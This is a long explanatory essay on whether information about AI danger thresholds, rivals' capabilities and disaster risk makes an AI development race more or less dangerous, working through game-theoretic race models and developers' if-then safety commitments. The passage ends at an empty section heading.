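# Can better knowledge of AI danger thresholds make an AI race more dangerous?

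## What is a danger threshold, and what can racers learn about it?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, and some governments, try to find out how capable a system can be before it becomes dangerous. Several companies have promised to add safeguards, or to halt, once one of their systems reaches that level. But these companies are competing, and a fact that would make a lone developer more careful may make a company with rivals hurry instead. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the fact is about.

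An AI race is a contest in which developers or states gain from being first and can go faster by taking less care. Taking care includes testing for weeks before a release, rolling out gradually, and devoting staff and computing power to safeguards rather than to the next model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as a tax on capability. It considers a race between two states towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all economically relevant thinking. Each state can pause, which carries no risk of disaster, or sprint, which carries a 15 percent risk, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives two countries a similar choice between developing at a baseline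 pace and accelerating by moving resources away from reducing risk.

The pressure also affects real AI companies. Abraham and colleagues point to Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, concedes that competition can push companies into a race to the bottom, in which each lowers its standards because the others do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry must now slow down, though he thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable.

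### Thresholds, tests and promises

A danger threshold is the level of capability beyond which an AI system could cause severe harm without safeguards. Help with biological weapons is the standard example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places one threshold at systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Lack of expertise stops most would-be attackers, so a system that supplied it on demand would increase the number of people who could carry out such an attack. A higher threshold covers novel weapons, for which an attacker would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

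The other common example is the automation of AI research. A system that does the work of AI researchers could speed up the development of its successors, and every other danger might then arrive before the defences against it. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. If a normal year's advances are worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace would bring two years' progress, worth an 81-fold increase.

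OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, words its threshold differently, as a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that progress at five times the normal rate for three months yields one extra year of progress, as does progress at twice the normal rate for a year. So the two companies may have much the same amount of acceleration in mind, if "several months" means three. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic already declared its research threshold met, based on what it expects from future models.

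Developers judge how near a system is to a threshold with a capability evaluation, a test of what the system can do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, describes the experiment evaluators would ideally run. They would ask determined people with no deep expertise to produce and release a weapon, give half of them the AI system, and compare the results. Since nobody can run that experiment, evaluators can either set participants comparable laboratory tasks with harmless materials, which is slow and expensive, or ask the system hard questions about biology. Answering the questions is easier than the real task, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score leaves it largely unclear whether the system could help someone carry out the real task.

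The two sorts of test can give very different results. Anterola and colleagues report that leading models score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, while human experts score about 22 percent. In Anthropic's own trials of help with a longer stretch of the work, however, Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.97, and evaluators judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and the dip may be noise. A system may also score badly only because the testers prompted it badly, or well because it memorised the answers. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the system has crossed it.

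An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability threshold, stated safeguards or a halt will follow. In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if" is the ability to coach a malicious person through building a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is that users must be reliably unable to extract that coaching, and terrorists must be very unlikely to steal the model. A developer that cannot ensure both should not release the model or even store it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to withholding a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Part of the appeal of such commitments is political. People who expect the dangerous capability next year and people who never expect it can sign the same promise, since the sceptics think it will require little of them beyond the testing.

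### Four things a racer can learn

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

In an AI race, true information can concern four quite different matters, and each of them figures in a different argument.

| What a racer learns about | Invented example | The argument that turns on it |
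|---|---|---|
| Rivals' capabilities | A competitor's unreleased model is six months ahead | Whether racers who can see one another's strength cut more safety, and whether luck in the outcome changes that |
| The location of the threshold | Models become useful to novice weapon-makers at a certain test score | Whether rivals stop short of a known line, and whether if-then commitments can hold them there |
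| The probability and size of the harm beyond it | A model past the line, without new safeguards, has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe | Whether fear of disaster restrains racers |
| The feasibility of a capability | Someone has built a system that automates a research team | Whether proof that a thing is possible draws others after it, which matters for who should see evaluation results |

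The best-known result in the field, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), belongs in the top row. In the paper's mathematical model, danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. This result cannot simply be carried over to danger thresholds, because the model contains no threshold. The chance of disaster depends only on how much safety the winner gave up, and every team understands that relation perfectly from the start. The paper varies only what the teams know about capability, so its model cannot show what would happen if they were unsure where danger begins and then found out.

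The location of the threshold and the harm beyond it are the two that are easiest to confuse. Threshold uncertainty means not knowing where the line is. A racer can be in that position and still be quite sure that crossing would be terrible, or can know the line exactly and have little idea what lies past it. Anterola and colleagues supply the arithmetic for the harm. For a given type of attack, expected harm per year is

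number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success,

and AI's contribution is the difference between that product with AI and without it. Capability is only one of the things that feed into this. A model that only its developer's staff can use may be past a threshold and add little expected harm, while the same model, free for anyone to download and modify, could add a great deal.

Biological weapons show how far a capability score and a probability of harm can drift apart. An attacker has to plan, acquire material, often enhance it, prepare it, deliver it and avoid detection, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an AI system raises the chance of good planning from one half to certainty. The overall chance doubles, but if the laboratory stages remain as hard as before, it may go from one in ten thousand to one in five thousand.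 (Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories and AI design tools are already wearing down those later stages, so nobody should treat this comfort as permanent.)

Something similar happened with AI research in 2026, when the independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's account of its models as of July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because whether a model has crossed the threshold is a separate question from how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

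The chance of harm beyond a threshold depends on how much care developers take. Amodei makes this point about AI risk in general, citing how carefully developers train a system, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Anyone who gives a figure such as "one in ten" therefore needs to say how much care they assume the developer takes.

Unlike the other things racers can learn, feasibility can matter even to a racer with no interest in danger. Bostrom observed that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to try to copy it and succeed. Roussel and colleagues reach a related conclusion about states: the surer both sides are that superintelligence is possible, the narrower the range of conditions in which a pause serves their interests. This is rather weak support, because the variable that represents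 doubt about feasibility in their model also makes the winner of the race harder to predict, and the two kinds of doubt could well affect a real government differently.

A single announcement can convey all four kinds of knowledge. Suppose a developer publishes an evaluation showing that its newest model can guide a novice through most of the steps to making a biological weapon. Competitors learn how strong the developer is, that such a model is possible, and roughly what test performance goes with real danger. If the evaluation discusses likely misuse, they also learn something about the harm. Some of this might make them cautious and some might make them hurry, so whether "transparency" is good or bad for a race is probably too coarse a question.

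### Three games

Most arguments about how racers respond use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose a leading developer and a laggard each decide whether to be careful or to rush, with these payoffs, the leader's first. (The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.)

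| | Laggard is careful | Laggard rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is careful** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **Leader rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both are careful, the laggard can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by rushing, so that pair of choices is not stable. If the leader is careful while the laggard rushes, the leader would drop from 3 to 2 by rushing too, and the laggard would drop from 2 to 1 by slowing down. Neither gains by switching, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be dangerous. Roussel and colleagues find the same pattern of a careful leader and a rushing laggard in part of their model. They call it Subversion, because the front-runner is far enough ahead to pause and the laggard sees that pause as its one chance to overtake.

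A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint. For two evenly matched developers, A and B, it might look like this, with A's payoff first:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **A rushes** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by rushing whether B is careful (7 instead of 5) or rushes (1 instead of 0). B reasons the same way, so both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by being careful. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the traditional names for the four payoffs: the reward for mutual cooperation (here 5), the temptation to defect (7), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0).

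In a coordination game, restraint is each player's best choice provided the other is also restrained. One change to the numbers is enough to produce it:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rushing against a careful rival now brings 3 instead of 7, so a developer that expects its rival to be careful prefers to be careful too. But a developer that expects its rival to rush still prefers to rush. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both rush, and the players' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) propose this ranking of payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the thinking people do. Katzke and Futerman (2025) likewise argue in *The Manhattan Trap*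 that a race to superintelligence is a coordination game, which they call a "trust dilemma", and not a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues disagree with more pessimistic writers largely about whether a single number, which combines the prize for winning with the chance that the rushed system ends in disaster, is nearer 7 or 3. Evidence that disaster is likelier or worse than the players had thought lowers this number, and can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Even then, a developer that has privately concluded that rushing is foolish will still rush if it thinks its rival has not. Abraham and colleagues therefore want coordination to rest on common knowledge of the risks. Their model assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the danger, so it cannot show what happens when only one of them learns something.

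News about a rival's strength affects a race differently. It changes a racer's estimate of how fast it must go to win, and therefore of how much safety it would have to give up. It does not change how likely a disaster is at any given level of care.

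## Why can knowing rivals' capabilities make a race more dangerous?

The main argument that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous comes from a model by Armstrong and colleagues, which Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued as a report in 2013 and the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. In the model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

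### The set-up

Some number of teams, n, race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains as how fast the team could go, given its talent, money and other resources, if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is random and independent of the others', with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely.

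Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The winner's s is the probability that the AI works; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0.4, a rival's success is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. At e = 1 it is just as bad, so a losing team gains nothing if the winner was careful.

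The quantity µ is the largest lead that capability alone could give a team, measured on a scale where going from complete safety to none adds one point to the team's score. A high µ therefore means that skill matters more than risk-taking. If µ is 10, the stronger team wins most races regardless of how safe anyone is, but if µ is 0.5, a team that drops its precautions can overtake any rival that keeps them.

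### How much safety each team chooses

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under three conditions. In each, they check whether a team would gain by reducing its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Doing so makes the team slightly more likely to win, but adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway.

**No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, so all the teams reason alike and choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which is the chance that its best rival was less than ε ahead. Turning a loss into a win changes its payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a gain of es. The benefit of trimming is therefore ε × es/µ, and the cost is ε/n. At the equilibrium these are equal, which gives

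s = µ/(en),

or 1 if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 largely did not know their own teams' capability, because they knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

With **private information**, a team knows only its own capability, x. It wins if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)^(n − 1). This probability is small for a weak team, so trimming safety does the team little expected harm, because extra risk hurts a team only when it wins.

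With two teams, the cost of trimming is ε × x/µ. The benefit is ε × es/µ again, except that it has to be divided by 1 − s′, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The reason for the division is that stronger teams spend part of their advantage on precautions. Scores therefore lie closer together than capabilities do, and a small cut overtakes more rivals. Setting benefit equal to cost gives es/(1 − s′) = x, and the solution is s = x/(1 + e). For any number of teams it is

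s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. Strong teams are careful and weak teams gamble.

**Public information.** Everyone knows everyone's capability, so what matters is the gap Δ between the strongest team and the runner-up. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To catch it, the runner-up would have to go down to s − Δ, and that would also be its payoff from winning. By losing it gets (1 − e)s. It has no reason to make the attempt if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which is the same as saying that s is no more than Δ/e. So the leader can afford

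s = Δ/e

and no more, up to the ceiling of 1. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, work out what the runner-up does in this case: it chooses 1 − e times the leader's safety. At full enmity, then, the runner-up takes no precautions at all, and the leader's safety is simply the size of its lead.

### What the formulas give

Finding the overall risk means averaging 1 − s over everything chance might deal out. With private information the result is

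1 − µn/((n + 1)(e(n − 1) + 1))

when µ is below e(n − 1) + 1, and (e(n − 1) + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) from there on. With public information it is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), to which one adds (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) when µ is larger than e.

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. With no information, s = 2/2 = 1 and the risk is zero. With private information it is 4/(3 × 4), or 33 percent. With public information it is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42 percent. Here are the same sums for some other values, still with two teams:

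| Enmity e | Capability range µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |

The first step, from no information to private information, adds risk in every row. The second step, letting the teams see one another's capabilities, can raise or lower the risk. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, it lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent. So in this model, knowing rivals' capabilities does not always make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues say this in the body of the paper, though they make a more sweeping claim in the abstract.

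### Close rivals and weak gamblers

An example with the same e = 1 and µ = 2 shows where the difference comes from. The teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team thinks it will probably win, so it chooses safety of 0.9 and the risk of disaster is 10 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team sees that its rival is close behind. Its lead is 0.1, so it chooses safety of 0.1 and the risk is 90 percent.

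Now suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1. Under private information, the stronger team doesn't know how weak its rival is, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40 percent risk. Under public information, it knows its rival won't catch up, so it takes every precaution and the risk falls to zero.

Public information therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, and its overall effect depends on how common each kind is. When µ is large, a race under private information is dangerous only if the winner is weak, which means every team must be weak, while a race under public information only requires the top two teams to be close. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, there is a 4 percent chance that both teams fall in the range where they gamble, and a 19 percent chance that they are close enough for the leader to cut safety. As µ grows, the risk under private information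 shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ, while the risk under public information shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

The reversal at low enmity happens because teams' scores bunch together. The risk under public information depends only on the ratio of µ to e, so halving both leaves it at 42 percent. Under private information, a team's safety level is its capability divided by a number that depends on enmity. Halving both µ and e halves the typical winner's capability but lowers that number only from 2 to 1.5, so the winner is less safe. A team's score is half its capability at e = 1 and a third at e = 0.5, so scores are closer together and a small cut in safety is more likely to put a team ahead. This makes cutting safety unusually effective even for teams that mind losing less. For two teams at e = 0.5, public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.7.

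Emery-Xu and colleagues give two historical examples. The satellite race was public, and the rivals were close. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American programme, but he reversed that after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The United States had a satellite up four months later. In the missile race, capabilities were private. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his arsenal without showing it, and American intelligence believed him. By 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

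These cases illustrate the logic but are weak evidence for it. The missile race depended on a false belief, whereas every team in the 2013 model has correct beliefs about the odds. Both cases also mainly show governments speeding up, not how much safety they gave up to do so.

### Adding teams

With no information, a new competitor increases the danger because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the benefit of trimming safety stays at ε × es/µ. With public information, a new competitor increases the danger because the top teams tend to be closer together. The average gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

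Private information is the exception. Each team of a given strength takes less care when it has more rivals, but the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the best of them is weak. When µ is low the first effect wins, and when µ is high the second does. For e = 0.5:

| Capability range µ | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
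| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually helps. One could object that a merged team has more resources than either of its parts, while their model draws a new team's capability from the same range as everyone else's. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, address this by holding the industry's total resources fixed and dividing them among more or fewer firms. Having more firms still raises risk, because some of those resources shift from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become, on average, a loss for them. Because two rather different models agree, I think the 2013 paper's finding about merging teams is better supported than anything it implies about information.

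### What the result depends on

Emery-Xu and colleagues single out one strong assumption, that the highest score always wins. Because of this rule, a tiny lead matters a great deal under public information. But when luck affects the outcome enough, public information becomes safer than private information, even at high enmity.

The assumption that only the winner's care matters does a lot of work too. A lab that comes second may still have run dangerous experiments along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count for a share of the total, up to one half. Applying their formulas to the example with e = 1 and µ = 2, with the winner's and loser's care counting equally and luck taken out, the risk with no information goes from 0 to 50 percent and the risk with private information from 33 to 67. Each team now bears the cost of only part of its own carelessness. Ignorance is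 still the safer condition, but the striking zero has gone, and it was never very robust. (In both of the standard examples µ equals en exactly, so any smaller µ would already have made the risk positive.)

The model also assumes that each team makes only one choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its safety a little at a time as the others do the same. But teams that can observe and respond to one another can also respond to restraint, and the effect of information changes in a model that allows for this.

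*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each push their technology forward until they decide to stop for good. Past a certain point, each would rather stop if the other does too. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But when each firm has some doubt that the other is rational enough to stop at all, faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, and early stopping breaks down until news becomes faster still.

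*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper by the same economists, deals more directly with hidden capability. It considers two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and each sees its rival's internal models only after a delay. A longer delay makes it more attractive to abandon a joint slow pace, because the firm that does so can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain a joint slow pace, however short the delay. When the risk is high, they can sustain one at any delay. When the risk is intermediate and also bounded, they can do so only if the delay is short enough.

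Secrecy reduces the danger in one model and increases it in the other, seemingly because capability represents different things. In the 2013 model, chance determines each team's capability before the race, so a team that learns a rival's capability learns nothing about how the rival is behaving. When capability accumulates, it reflects how hard the rival has been racing, and a firm that can observe it can make its own restraint conditional on the rival's. Real AI developers have both kinds of capability, since some started with more money and better researchers, and all of them keep choosing how fast to go.

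Letting laggards catch up also means that a wider gap does not always lower risk. In the 2013 model, with public information, a wider gap never makes the winner less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses states that can wait and learn to make a technology safer before they deploy it. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap in that analysis lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

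One experiment has tested how people behave when the choice repeats. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

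Fernández Domingos and Han had expected more caution at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. But players were markedly more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. The second result is less certain because it came from an exploratory analysis, applies to players who had both just played Safe, and reached statistical significance only when the analysis also took account of first-round choices.

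This partly fits the 2013 model, in which the runner-up also takes less care than the leader whenever enmity is above zero. But at middling enmity, the model's runner-up becomes more careful as the gap widens, because a gamble it cannot win is pointless. The players who fell behind became less careful, perhaps because they thought they could still catch up, as people often can in a race with several rounds to go. The experiment also doesn't test the information result itself. All the players could follow the race as it went, so there was no uninformed group to compare them with, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks.

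Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model leaves out agreements between teams, though they hope that friendlier teams might make some. Bova and colleagues add one to the model, a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits, and show that it has exactly the same effect as reducing enmity. The 2013 paper's advice on secrecy has a drawback, because teams that keep their knowledge secret also find it harder to trust one another. EA Forum's *AI race* adds that merely publicising the paper's result could encourage secrecy.

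### A race with no danger line

In the 2013 model, capability is not dangerous in itself. A team with the highest possible capability and full precautions causes no disasters, and under private information the most capable teams are the safest, because they have the least need to skimp on precautions to win. The idea behind a danger threshold is nearly the opposite, that capability itself becomes dangerous beyond some level. The model also gives teams no option to stop. A team that chooses complete safety still tries to build the AI, and some team always succeeds.

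A company that runs a capability evaluation on its own system and keeps the score private moves partway from no information to private information. In the standard example, the full step raises the risk from 0 to 33 percent, and making everything public adds only 9 points more. Taken literally, the model would count against developers testing their own systems, but developers run these tests largely to find out whether a system is dangerous, and the model leaves out that kind of information.

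A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI arms race* made the related objection that a lab's investment in safety can change a great deal over time, and may rise sharply if its leaders come to believe that their current or upcoming work could be catastrophic. The commenter saw this as a reason to doubt the finding about a team's knowledge of its own progress, but did not extend that doubt to the finding about rivals. That distinction seems right, since a test result about a lab's own system can also serve as a warning.

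Suppose an evaluation shows that the leading developer's model is just short of being able to help a novice build a biological weapon, and that the runner-up's is slightly further back. The two companies now know that they are close to each other, and the 2013 model gives a reason to expect both to cut corners on safety. They also know that they are close to the danger threshold. How this affects them depends on whether they can stop before the threshold and whether each expects the other to stop. Neither question arises in the 2013 model, where companies choose only how carefully to finish the race.

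## Does the result hold when luck helps decide the race?

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, the team with the highest score wins the race, however small its lead. Research is seldom that predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give an example in a plain-language summary of their own model. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons for a nuclear reaction, but Soviet scientists, who were behind in the race, had already discovered that graphite would work and failed to use it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model keeps the structure of the 2013 model but lets luck help decide the winner.

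### A weighted lottery

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race between two states, whose scores are still capability minus safety. But a higher score now only improves a state's odds. A state whose score is d above its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

which economists call a logistic contest function. The number m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, whatever anyone does. For higher values, it helps to remember that dropping every precaution adds 1 to a state's score. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent. At m = 20, a lead of 0.1 is already enough to win 88 percent of the time. As m goes to infinity, any lead wins for certain, and the equilibrium turns back into the one in the 2013 model.

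Decisiveness, m, measures how reliably the better score wins. It is separate from the range µ, which measures how unequal the racers can be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search through many ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is a new version of an existing one.

Two evenly matched rivals who know each other's strength show what luck does. If one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε × m/4. Turning a loss into a win is worth es, as in the 2013 model, where e is enmity and s is the safety level. The extra risk costs ε/2, because each state wins half the time. At the equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, so

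s = 2/(em),

or 1 if that comes to more than 1. At full enmity, the rivals take every precaution as long as m is no more than 2. They choose a safety level of one half at m = 4 and one tenth at m = 20. Without luck, they would drop their precautions altogether.

### Close races and lopsided ones

The two pairs of racers from the earlier example, at full enmity and with public information, show that luck does not help in every race. In the close pair, the capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. In the distant pair they are 1.2 and 0.1. Solving the model for each pair gives these risks of disaster:

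| Decisiveness m | Close pair | Distant pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 7% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% |
| 6 | 66% | 12% |
| No luck | 90% | 0% |

Luck makes the close race much safer, because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory. It makes the lopsided race somewhat more dangerous, because the weaker state, which has little reason to be careful, now sometimes wins.

Revealing capabilities therefore still calms lopsided races and sharpens close ones, but luck weakens the second effect much more than the first. To see which is larger overall, Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all the capabilities that chance might deal out, using µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9. Working through their equations at a few values of m gives roughly these risks:

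| Decisiveness m | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| 20 | 16% | 49% | 55% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Public information is the safer condition below about m = 6, and the riskier one above it. This is the paper's main result, and it limits the 2013 warning about openness to races that performance almost entirely decides. Even there the difference is modest at these values. It is about six percentage points at m = 20, and it vanishes when there is no luck at all. (With a wider range of capabilities, such as µ = 2, public information remains clearly riskier even without luck.)

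Luck makes much more difference under public information because it matters most when the two scores are level. In the 2013 model, a leader with a small advantage uses all of it for extra precautions, so the scores end up exactly level. A little luck then sharply reduces what a state can gain by cutting safety. Under private information, the winner's score is usually well above the loser's, so a little luck changes few results and the states barely adjust.

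Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the no-information column is never higher than the private one, at any level of decisiveness. A state that doesn't know its own strength can't learn that it is weak, so it has no reason to gamble. But Emery-Xu and colleagues regard the no-information condition as a lower bound on what real states know, because it assumes that a state can't even tell whether its money and scientists help it make progress.

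Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty leaves more room for a pause, which supports the same conclusion. In their model, racing is the only stable outcome when the two states are nearly equal and neither fears disaster enough. The two models share much of their structure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were built on different assumptions.

### When the loser's carelessness counts

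Races also become more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. This can happen if a race involves a series of risky steps. The United States, for instance, failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 before its first success.

Suppose the winner's safety counts for a share γ of the total and the loser's for the rest. With no information, each state's safety level is then its old level (before applying the ceiling of 1) multiplied by

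γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

The first term is the share of a state's own care that counts if it wins. The second is the share that counts if it loses, scaled down because a state benefits less from a rival's success. At enmity of 0.9 and equal shares, the terms add up to 0.55. In the table's m = 6 case, safety would fall from 0.95 to about 0.52, and the risk of disaster would rise from 5 to 48 percent.

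This is a public goods problem, because each state's precautions also benefit its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare it to air pollution, where countries have cut emissions of sulphur more than those of nitrogen oxides because they keep more of the benefit from cutting sulphur.

When enmity is below 1, weak states become more careful, since their choices now matter even if they lose. But moderately strong states become the most dangerous, and they win more often, so the net effect is more risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should focus less on the weakest racers and more on the capable ones, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

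### Hostile laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can wait and learn instead of choosing once. Each state understands the technology at level 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it may move up a level. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race without a disaster lowers a state's payoff by e, the enmity.

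Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Any system the laggard can build is new to it, and in one of the draft's examples, each attempt to use such a system has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful system that it now understands, with a 1 percent chance of disaster. A laggard that is willing to gamble therefore becomes less dangerous by catching up.

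Whether it is willing to gamble depends on the enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with level 1 technology ends the race. (An attempt can also simply fail, in which case the race goes on.) There are three cases:

- If the product is small, neither state deploys anything until one of them has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.
- If it is moderate, the laggard holds off while it is behind, but both states deploy once they are level. A close race is then more dangerous than a lopsided one.
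- If it is large, the laggard gambles from behind, and the lopsided race is the more dangerous.

The boundary between the first two cases is twice the risk of deploying the well-understood version, which is 0.02 in the example. If two level states both wait, each loses the race half the time, for an average loss of e/2. A state that deploys early avoids that loss if the attempt ends the race, but it risks disaster. Deploying early is better than waiting if e/2 times the chance of ending the race exceeds the risk of disaster.

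The third case reverses the 2013 model's result that a wide, visible gap is safe. That result depended on the laggard's gamble being futile. If the laggard has a real chance of winning from behind, through luck or by acting before the leader has finished, learning that it is behind may provoke it to gamble. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues report that the pattern mostly survives when they add more racers or remove the perfectly safe third level. But they always assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, so real races could turn out worse.

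In their model, safety research can also backfire. At enmity of 0.3, both states use their most powerful version whenever an attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can too. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 18 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race, because the laggard would no longer hold back. Larger improvements do reduce the overall risk, and lower enmity never increases it.

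### Do the historical cases test the model?

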